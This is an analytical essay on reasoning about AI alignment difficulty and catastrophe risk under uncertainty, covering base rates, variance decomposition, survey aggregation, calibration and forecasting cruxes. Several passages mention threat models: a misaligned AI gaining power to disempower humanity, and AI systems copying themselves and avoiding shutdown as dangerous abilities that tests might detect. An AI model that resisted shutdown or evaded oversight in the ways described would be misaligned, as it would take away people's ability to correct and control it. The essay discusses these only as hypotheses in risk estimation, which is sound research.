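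The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of its solutions were part of OpenAI's October release. At 1% a year, we would expect fewer than 0.2 solutions among 68 conjectures in three months, so 17 solutions in that time is about a hundred times the old rate. The conjectures are not fully independent (seven concern the same kind of set, for example), but that can't explain such a large difference.

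A sudden change like this is a problem for the threshold model because the model measures difficulty in fixed units, and a new tool can greatly reduce the hours or dollars needed for many problems at once. Neither the old base rates nor the rate since August is a safe guide to the next decade. The old rates describe people working without such tools, and the recent rate may reflect a backlog of problems that suited the new tools.

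The Riemann hypothesis may be another example. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof he had produced with Claude. The mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain it was correct, but nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the Lean statement matched the hypothesis.

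### Does alignment belong with these problems?

Alignment fits Cotton-Barratt's description of ignorance well. It has no close precedent, and informed people compare its difficulty to anything from the steam engine to P versus NP. A commenter on Kwa's essay estimates that 20 researchers working for five years would already have spent about 100,000 hours on it, without any consensus on a solution. If we start from that figure, set an upper limit of 100 million hours, and assume a one-third chance that the problem is insoluble, the next doubling of hours again has a 6.7% chance of success.

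This prior is a useful check on more confident estimates, such as the earlier guess that people have done 10% to 20% of the work. If that guess is right, two or three more doublings will be enough. The prior gives only a 20% chance that three will be enough. The guess could still be right, but anyone who makes it should have evidence specific to alignment.

There are also strong reasons to keep alignment out of this group. The calculation uses the lack of a solution as evidence that D is large, which makes sense only if people would recognise one. A computer can check a proof of an Erdős conjecture, but people could have a working alignment method without knowing that it works.

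Conjectures also differ from alignment in that a disproof counts as success. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) counts 336 problems with proofs and 139 with disproofs as of 17 October. If only a proof counted as success, 29% of these problems would have been insoluble. For alignment, a proof that no method can work would settle the question but leave developers without a method. Base rates for settling conjectures therefore leave out the distinction that matters most for alignment, which is whether a working method exists. The 29% isn't an estimate for alignment either, since it depends on which way people happened to phrase each conjecture.

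Alignment may not have a single threshold, since its difficulty varies with the system and the standard of success, and partial solutions can be valuable.

These differences make it unwise to borrow a figure such as 1% a year for alignment. They affect the log-uniform prior less, because it assumes only that we don't know the scale of the difficulty, though using it still requires a definite threshold and a unit of resources. Some theoretical problems within alignment research are much closer to ordinary conjectures. For example, someone could settle whether any heuristic estimator has all six properties on Christiano and colleagues' list by constructing one or proving that none exists.

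## How much of an AI catastrophe estimate is ignorance and how much is chance?

Suppose a company plans to deploy an AI system 60 times, and a researcher puts the risk that any one deployment causes a catastrophe at 5%. If the deployments are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95.

She might instead have credence 0.05 that the system has a flaw that makes every deployment fail, and be sure that it is safe if it has no such flaw. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then only 5%. In both cases, her estimate for the next deployment is 5%.

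The two cases also differ after a safe first deployment. The risk of the second deployment is still 5% in the first case, but it is 0 in the second because the flaw would already have appeared.

### Splitting the variance

Let p be the chance that a deployment causes a catastrophe, given everything the deployments have in common. The researcher may be unsure of p, so let m be its mean over her credences. If we score a catastrophe as 1 and a safe deployment as 0, the variance of the score has two parts:

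m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first part is chance, the uncertainty she would still have if she learned p. (The same average determined how much extra effort could achieve in Forethought's model.) The second part is her ignorance of p.

| Belief about p (the mean is always 5%) | Chance | Ignorance | At least one catastrophe in 60 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5% | 0.0475 | 0 | 95% |
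| 1% or 9%, equally likely | 0.0459 | 0.0016 | 72% |
| 100% with credence 0.05, otherwise 0% | 0 | 0.0475 | 5% |

The two parts always add up to 0.0475, because the total depends only on m. A single figure of 5% therefore doesn't determine how much of the total comes from each part.

In the middle row, ignorance makes up only 3% of the variance for one deployment but 68% for 60 deployments, because the variance of the number of failures in n deployments is n times the chance part plus n² times the ignorance part. The expected number of failures in 60 deployments is 3 in every row, but the standard deviation is 1.7 in the first row and 13 in the last.

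### Settled facts can add up too

One writer on AI risk argued that if running a system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a 95% chance. The writer later withdrew the argument, saying that it works only if the 5% comes entirely from chance, because ignorance doesn't compound from month to month.

Readers pointed out that chance doesn't always compound either. If a random event during training has a 5% chance of giving a system bad values, and every copy shares those values, the risk is 5% no matter how many copies people run.

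Ignorance of settled facts can also compound when each trial depends on a different fact. Suppose a trained system goes badly wrong on 1% of all possible questions. Which questions these are is already fixed, but nobody knows, so someone who asks 100 unrelated questions has about a 63% chance of hitting at least one. Similarly, if you bet 60 times that the same remote digit of pi is a 7, your credence that you will win is still 1/10, but if you bet on 60 different remote digits, you should be 99.8% confident of winning at least once.

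The split between ignorance and chance depends on whether the failures have a common cause. The "chance" part of the variance can include settled facts if they differ from one deployment to the next and nobody can predict them.

Most real cases are probably mixed. If the researcher has credence 0.025 in a shared flaw, and otherwise gives each deployment an independent risk of about 2.6%, the risk is again 5% per deployment. Over 60 deployments it is 79%, much closer to the independent case than to the shared one. The risk may also fall with time, as it does for new software, which often fails soon after it starts running. For systems with a roughly constant risk per second, one reader recommended estimating the risk over the system's whole life instead, because they expected people to have much better intuitions about that. The writer replied that a rate is still useful to someone who plans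 to run a system only briefly.

### A survey with a headline of 1.6%

In 2022 a health economist tried to account for ignorance in an estimate of AI risk. The economist started with a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six steps. For example, alignment must be hard, and a misaligned system must gain enough power to disempower humanity. The economist then asked 42 readers of blogs and forums that discuss AI risk for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones.

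Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord devised the next part of the method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About a third of the results were below 1%, more than half below 3%, and 7.6% above 35%.

Many of the results are low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% doesn't raise it.

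The economist's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. It is calculated by converting each of the 5,000 risks into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability.

This figure can't be right if the results represent different ways the world might be. The 7.6% of worlds with a risk above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk. By the rules of probability, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean, which was 9.7%.

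A bet shows why the arithmetic mean is the right average for decisions. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Over many such bets, you would win a quarter of the time and gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives only a 9% chance of winning, so if you used it, you would wrongly refuse the bet.

In the economist's defence, the geometric mean of odds has done well in tests of combining several people's forecasts, and it may be a good way to pool different readings of the same evidence. But the economist also described the results as worlds we might live in, and the geometric mean is the wrong way to average over those.

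Picking the answers at random also assumes that a respondent's answers to different steps are unrelated. If one respondent gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%, their own overall risks are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average is only 2.6%, because all six answers come from the pessimist just once in 64 tries on average. Mixing makes sense if the two disagree about each step for separate reasons, but not if the pessimist has a general view of AI that makes all six steps seem likely. Assuming independence raised the risk from 5% to 95% in the earlier example, but here it lowers the risk from 47% to 2.6%.

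| How the six answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Some answers were missing, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but most of the drop from 17.3% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. The 1.6% headline estimate also depended on a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when the economist left out the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step.

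### What the spread is good for

The economist cared more about the spread of results than about the headline figure, and a spread can be useful. Suppose your house has a 10% risk of fire in the coming year. A builder tells you that the risk is 50% a year if a certain bad electrician did the wiring, and 1% if he didn't. Your 10% then implies a credence of about 18% that he did. You now know to find out who did the wiring, and you would act differently depending on the answer. Your risk over five years also changes, to 22% from the 41% you would get with an independent 10% risk each year.

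The economist similarly recommended more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and thought the most informative question was whether people could contain a misaligned AI system.

However, the survey doesn't separate ignorance from chance. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and another because he thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. The results would look the same if all 42 respondents answered for the first reason or all for the second, although research could reveal much more in the second case.

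Disagreement between respondents is just as hard to interpret. If a quarter of them give a step almost no chance and the rest think it nearly certain, they may disagree about a settled fact, such as how networks respond to training. Or they may agree about that and disagree about something people can still influence, such as whether only careful developers will be able to afford powerful systems.

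### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. The table sorts these by how much is already settled.

| Route to survival | What is already settled | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Whether any method people could afford would work | How hard people look for one |
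| Cultural plateau: humanity bans such systems | Very little | Whether governments agree, and whether the ban lasts |
| Alignment: powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | What each fully specified training method produces | Which methods developers use, and how people treat the systems |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Which hidden intentions each fully specified test would reveal | Whether everyone keeps using good tests, and how often they make mistakes |

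Someone might give both plateaus, the technical one and the one caused by a ban, a 50% chance for very different reasons. Her 50% for the technical plateau mostly reflects ignorance, which further progress in AI would reduce, while her 50% for a ban is mostly a forecast of events and decisions. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could prompt a ban, particularly if an AI system was clearly at fault and developers couldn't easily have prevented it, but nobody can check today whether one will happen.

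To estimate the risk of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each of four routes to survival fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The risk is 0.01% if each of these probabilities is 10%, 6.25% if each is 50%, and 66% if each is 90%.

These figures depend partly on how many parts we divide the question into. Someone who answers "50%" to each part because she has no idea gets 6.25% with four routes and 1.6% with Carlsmith's six steps.

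The words "given that the earlier ones have failed" matter because two routes may depend on the same settled fact. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 10% chance of failing if people can learn to read a network's intentions, and a 90% chance if they can't. If both cases are equally likely, each route has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is 41%, rather than the 25% it would be if they were independent. If each plateau also has a 50% chance of failing, the overall risk rises from 6.25% to about 10%.

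Oversight also has to work for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even small risks build up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. An independent risk of 0.1% a year becomes 63% over a thousand years. This argument is strong if the risk comes from operators' mistakes or a steady supply of new systems, but weaker if most of the risk comes from one fact about whether oversight can work at all, since people would probably discover that fact early.

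### Disputes about the distinction

Researchers in machine learning often try to measure epistemic and aleatory uncertainty separately, but they don't agree on what to measure. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) describes a model left with two hypotheses: an outcome is certain to happen, or it is certain not to. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between those hypotheses, which makes it as large as possible here. Others define it by how many hypotheses remain, which makes it close to zero.

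The variance of p supports the first group's view. It is 0.25 if p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only 0.083 if p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The mean is 50% in both cases. Variance is the right measure for working out whether failures will occur together, but it is a poor guide to how much evidence someone needs, because one observation would settle whether p is 0 or 1, while estimating p in the second case would take many.

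Researchers also disagree about models that are too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Some count the error that remains as aleatory because more data will never remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would. The two kinds have also proved hard to measure separately. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports a comparison of twelve methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they were measuring almost the same thing.

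Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who wrote about uncertainty in engineering, concluded that modellers choose which uncertainties to label as ignorance and which as chance, and that the labels show which ones they intend to reduce. The same uncertainty can therefore count as chance in one model and ignorance in another. A forecaster might treat a government's decision on an AI ban as chance, while an adviser who has seen the draft law already knows the answer.

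We can avoid much of this dispute by asking about two deployments instead of one. If deployments are independent once we know p, then

P(both fail) = m² + variance of p.

Suppose the researcher puts the risk of each deployment at 5%, and says that one failure would raise her estimate for the next to 8.2%. The probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.082 = 0.0041, so the variance is 0.0041 − 0.0025 = 0.0016, as in the middle row of the first table. She can say how much one failure would raise her estimate without deciding what counts as chance.

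### Estimates without a single probability

Some people don't want to give a probability at all, but when they try to express their ignorance, they can still end up with a definite figure that depends on an arbitrary limit. Suppose a cosmologist knows nothing about a risk and spreads his credence evenly over every power of ten from 10^(−100) to 1. His median is 10^(−50), but his mean is 1 in 230, nearly all of it from the top of the range. If he had set the upper limit at 1% instead of 1, the mean would have been about 1 in 23,000.

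Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting ignorance separately. The main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three answers to the question of whether you will roll a star:

- Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6, since you know of one star.
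- Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against, is 4/6, since four sides could have stars.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

The last answer is the least secure. If you think each hidden side has a 50% chance of having a star, the probability is 5/12.

An expert can report all this as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the star, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

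The same probability can describe very different states of knowledge. An expert who assigns 0.25 to Belief in a catastrophe, 0.75 to the evidence against one and 0 to ignorance has a probability of 0.25 and thinks the evidence is complete. An expert who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 has the same probability, but the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.997. In a study Lohn considers, sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a more worried group put it at 0.25. Lohn infers from the arguments each group found persuasive that their Beliefs differed, although mathematically both could have had a Belief of 0.0005 and differed only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they didn't know. The worried group pointed to cases in which more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend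 to be slow.

Lohn combines the estimates of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean, and on which rule we use for conflicting evidence. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, whereas Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
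|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

Lohn admits that these rules can give strange results, that no rule is always best, and that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those questions seem useful because the answers could show whether two experts disagree because they have different evidence or just because they treat their ignorance differently.

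Belief and Plausibility are less useful for making the decision itself. Any claim that nobody has evidence against has a Plausibility of 1, so you can't tell from a high Plausibility which risks deserve money. Similarly, if only a calculation counts as evidence, the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, and so does the claim that it isn't. Someone betting on the digit would do better giving 7 a probability of 1/10.

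## Can credences about settled facts be scored?

Checking one digit of pi can't show whether a credence of 1/10 that it is a 7 was sensible, but checking a hundred digits would show much more. Researchers have scored thousands of credences in settled facts this way, mostly about quiz questions. The results give some idea of how far to trust a single credence about alignment.

### Putting a cost on a credence

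One test is calibration, which is how closely each stated credence matches the share of claims given that credence that prove true. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) imagine a judge who gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent claims, only 25 of which are true. A single false claim would have been weak evidence that the judge was poorly calibrated, but 9,975 false claims are strong evidence.

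A scoring rule gives each credence a penalty that depends on whether the claim is true. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), as in the accuracy argument for the axioms. A credence of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Some writers also score the credence in the claim's negation, which doubles both penalties.

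The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people minimise their expected cost by stating the credence they really have. If your credence is p and you state q, your expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. Other rules can reward exaggeration. If the cost were the plain difference instead of its square, someone with credence 0.8 would expect to pay 0.32 for saying "0.8" and only 0.20 for saying "1".

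The formula doesn't depend on whether the claim is about the past or the future, or on whether the claim could have been false. The table applies the formula to the claim "this digit is a 7" for each of the first 100 decimal places of pi, eight of which are 7s.

| Credence that the digit is a 7 | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.080 |
| Always 0.1 | 0.074 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Always 1 | 0.920 |
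| 0 or 1, after computing the digit | 0 |

A logically omniscient reasoner would receive no penalty. Someone who can't do the calculation and treats every digit alike can hardly do better than answer 0.1. The Brier score barely distinguishes 0.1 from 0, but a logarithmic rule, which is also proper, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who is certain of a falsehood.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good score. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and two of three forecasters can sort the claims into a likely group of 50, with 40 true claims, and an unlikely group of 50, with 10 true claims.

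| Credences | Calibration | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every claim | Perfect | 0.25 |
| 0.8 for the likely group, 0.2 for the unlikely group | Perfect | 0.16 |
| 1 for the likely group, 0 for the unlikely group | Poor | 0.20 |

The third forecaster is badly overconfident but still scores better than the first, who can't tell the claims apart. Dawid notes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster could be well calibrated just by quoting the long-term frequency of rain every day.

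### Quiz questions

In the standard experiment, people read a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They choose one and state their confidence in it, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The experimenters already know the answers, so they can score the credences immediately.

By 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues had reported that people were overconfident in most tasks of this kind. People did even worse when they gave ranges for unknown quantities, as 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them. Weather forecasters, who had years of practice at giving probabilities, were well calibrated. Psychologists also found a hard-easy effect, in which people are more overconfident on harder questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

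Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suggested that the trouble lay in how experimenters chose the questions. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger might rely on a clue, such as whether only one has a football team in the top league. Among West German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs, so 91% confidence would be about right. But quiz writers like questions for which the usual clues mislead. For example, almost everyone wrongly thinks that New York is farther north than Rome.

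To test this idea, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 West German cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Correct when 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 72.4% |
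| Randomly drawn cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | 90.8% |

Students were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points on the general-knowledge questions but not on the city questions, although they were still wrong about 9% of the time when they felt certain. In a second experiment with 97 new students, overconfidence was roughly 15 points on general knowledge and 2 to 4 points on cities.

Critics objected that the city questions were easier. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) therefore compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% for both, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones. Among hard sets where people got the same share right (65%), overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. The choice of questions seems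 to explain about half of the overconfidence on hard questions. Harvey (1997) also concluded that some overconfidence remains when the questions are representative.

Much of the hard-easy effect may come from the way experimenters measure it. Someone who gets only half the answers right can't be underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%, and someone who gets them all right can't be overconfident. An unlucky choice of questions also lowers the share of right answers and raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. In data from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that each 10-point fall in the share of right answers went with a 6-point rise in overconfidence. After they corrected for both problems, the rise was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) showed mathematically that judges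 of every type almost always display the effect, which makes it weak evidence about how people think.

The same people can therefore be well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on how the questions are chosen. Researchers tend to discuss disputed and surprising claims about alignment rather than a random sample, and familiar clues may be least reliable for such claims.

People may do better when they judge a whole group of answers together. After every 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the students how many they had got right. On general knowledge, the students' average confidence implied about 33 right answers, but they estimated 25, close to the true figure of 26. On the cities, they estimated 27 but had 36 right. Gigerenzer and colleagues think the students relied on their experience of earlier quizzes, which was a good guide to the general knowledge questions but not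 to the city questions.

### Learning to be calibrated

Warnings and rewards don't seem to reduce overconfidence much. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students that most people overestimate their knowledge, and offered half of them a prize (20 marks or a bottle of champagne) for the best performance. Neither the warning nor the prize made the students less overconfident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training could improve people's calibration in only three sessions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

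People may learn a correction that suits only the questions they practised on. Someone who learns on a hard quiz to subtract ten percentage points from her confidence will be underconfident on an easy one.

Settled conjectures could similarly test credences in mathematical statements. About 71% of the settled Erdős problems that Willems counted ended in proofs rather than disproofs. Someone who had given each statement a probability of 0.71 would have been perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of about 0.21, without understanding any of them. A mathematician whose credences are informative should have a lower error. But the conjectures that people settle first may be unlike the rest, just as quiz questions are unlike randomly drawn ones. Polls such as Gasarch's can't replace this test because they concern a single claim.

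### Language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of factual and mathematical questions and compare its probabilities with the right answers. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found them poorly calibrated. They then tried to improve the models' calibration by training them further or adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

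Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Larger models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. Results were also encouraging on open-ended questions, where a model first proposed an answer and then gave a probability that the answer was correct.

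Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. This skill carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the models were less well calibrated. The models gave a higher probability of knowing the answer when a mathematical problem came with hints. They were right to become more confident, although a logically omniscient reasoner would not have needed the hints.

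These models are much older than the systems of 2025 and 2026, so the results don't show how well calibrated current systems are. A fair test of a new model also needs questions whose answers it couldn't have memorised. Open conjectures are suitable, and some are now resolved quickly. If someone had recorded a model's credences in August 2026 for the 68 Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom chose, they could have scored 17 of them within three months, though those 17 were probably among the easier conjectures.

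### One credence about alignment

Credences about settled facts can therefore be judged good or bad as a group. This doesn't help much in judging the researcher's credence of 0.3 that method M works, because a single score (0.49 if M works, 0.09 if it doesn't) can't show whether 0.3 was reasonable.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly criticises estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It argues that no outcome could show an estimate of 30% to be wrong, so the number gives us no information about the world. This goes too far, because a single result can favour one person's credence over another's. If one researcher gives M a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, M's success should multiply our trust in the first, relative to the second, by nine. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the factor is only about 1.7. Extinction is a special case because nobody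 would be left to score the estimates.

The essay is more persuasive about track records. When a good forecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the figure is useful because her many other forecasts have been well calibrated. She built that record on questions with short time horizons, similar past cases and regular feedback. A claim about aligning systems far more capable than today's has no close precedents, and feedback may come slowly or too late.

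The training experiments give another reason for caution, because they found limited carry-over between tasks that were probably much more alike than trivia and alignment are. A poor record on trivia is a reason to doubt someone who claims to be 99% sure about alignment, but a good record is only weak evidence that another person's estimate of 30% is about right.

### Scoring nearer claims

A partial remedy is to score claims that bear on the large one but whose answers will be known sooner. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such claims in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events.

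The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they remained so far apart.

They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

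An invented example shows why even a good crux may settle so little.

| | Worried expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the tests will find dangerous abilities | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 40% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 10% | 0% |
| Risk now | 25% | 0.1% |

The gap between the worried expert and the sceptic is now 24.9 points. It would grow to 39 points if the tests found dangerous abilities, and shrink to 10 if they didn't. The worried expert's credences imply an average future gap of 24.5 points, almost the same as now, while the sceptic's imply 12.9. Each expects her own view to stay the same on average, so each expects any narrowing of the gap to come from a change in the other's view.

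The answers in 2030 will also show which group made better short-term forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much this should affect anyone's view of the risk by 2100. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Both dates fall after 2030, so a group could be right about everything up to then and still be wrong about what happens later.

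### Many questions, few tests

Asking more questions helps less if the answers depend on the same fact. Suppose a researcher has credence 0.7 in each of 20 claims, all of which are true if networks tend to learn honest behaviour and false if they don't. If she states all her credences before learning any of the answers, she will look badly calibrated even if 0.7 was a reasonable credence, because either all 20 claims will be true or none will.

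If she learns each answer before the next question, she will say "0.7" once and then be certain of the other 19. Her record will look superb, but only the first forecast will have been a real test. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a person who obeys the axioms of probability always expects to be calibrated if she learns every earlier result before her next forecast. If she gets no such feedback and the order of the claims doesn't matter to her, she expects to be calibrated only if she considers the claims independent.

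Most related claims are only partly linked. If n claims have the same probability and each pair has correlation r, the share that prove true varies as much as it would for

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent claims.

| Correlation between claims | 20 claims count as | 100 claims count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

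If the correlation between claims is 0.5, even a million of them provide no more evidence than two independent claims. Rosenberg and colleagues expect their cruxes to be correlated, because AI systems are more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems in worlds where METR finds signs of power-seeking. They don't know how strong the correlations are.

Estimates of unrelated facts are linked when the same person makes them. Dawid discusses quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. If someone estimates many such quantities and 80% of the true values are above her median estimates, she should suspect that she tends to guess low. In *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, Harrison concludes that people who are unsure of their own calibration never regard any two events as independent. This link makes a track record useful, because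 errors on old questions are evidence about likely errors on new ones.

The axioms leave little room for such warnings. Dawid proves that a forecaster who obeys the axioms and learns each result before the next forecast must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run, which no sensible forecaster is. Christensen's man with sweaty palms faced a similar conflict between obeying the axioms and doubting his own reliability.

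Researchers could score ways of reasoning as well as people. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were usually a poor guide to the future. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether the worried group trusts such arguments on most subjects or only on AI, which might be special pleading. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than those who don't. Researchers could collect many-step arguments about unrelated subjects, record people's credences in the conclusions, and score those credences as the answers become known.

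## Can one work from an assumption about difficulty without believing it?

A researcher who can't test her credence that alignment is hard still has to decide what to work on. She may think alignment is probably easy but design her project as if it were hard. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means taking a claim as a premise for some purpose, however likely one thinks it is.

### Acceptance and belief

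*Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* (Soter) gives the example of a lawyer who believes her client is guilty. In court she accepts that the client is innocent, and argues and plans accordingly, but she needn't do so at brunch with her friends. She can decide to accept the client's innocence because her job requires it, but she can't decide to believe it for that reason, since her beliefs respond to evidence. In a more ordinary case, a friend who is usually late promises to be on time for lunch. You may expect him to be late and still arrive early yourself, without making other plans.

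Scientists and engineers also work from claims they don't believe. Engineers can plan a spacecraft's route with Newton's law of gravity, although they know that Einstein's theory has replaced it. Their credence that the law is exactly true is close to 0, but its errors are usually too small to affect the route. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" in a slightly different sense. Soter notes that a scientist who accepts a theory in van Fraassen's sense should still believe that it is empirically adequate, which roughly means that it is right about everything people can observe.

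L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contains the classic account of the distinction. Cohen holds that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. He also thinks that accepting a claim, unlike believing it, commits a person to whatever she can see follows from it. If the researcher accepts that alignment is hard, and sees that tests would then be unreliable, she must plan for unreliable tests too.

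Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. He distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition. Someone proving that there is no largest prime supposes that there is one but doesn't act on it, whereas a researcher who accepts an assumption about how hard alignment is acts on it when she designs her project. If a government minister asks her how likely it is that alignment is hard, she should still report her actual credence.

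### When an unlikely assumption is useful

To use invented numbers, suppose she has credence 0.8 that alignment is easy and 0.2 that it is hard. Suppose also that her project would raise the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point if alignment is easy, since things would probably go well anyway, and by 10 points if it is hard.

| Case | Credence | Gain in this case | Contribution to the expected gain |
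|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 0.8 | 1 point | 0.8 points |
| Alignment is hard | 0.2 | 10 points | 2.0 points |

The hard case contributes 2.0 of the 2.8 points, so she should favour it when choosing between designs. A design that is 50% more effective in the hard case and 50% less effective in the easy one has an expected gain of 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4 points. The opposite change gives 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 points. She can therefore design the project for the hard case while thinking that case unlikely.

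Her credence still matters, because with these gains the hard case contributes more than the easy case only if her credence in it is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a credence of 0.05, the hard case would contribute 0.5 points and the easy case 0.95.

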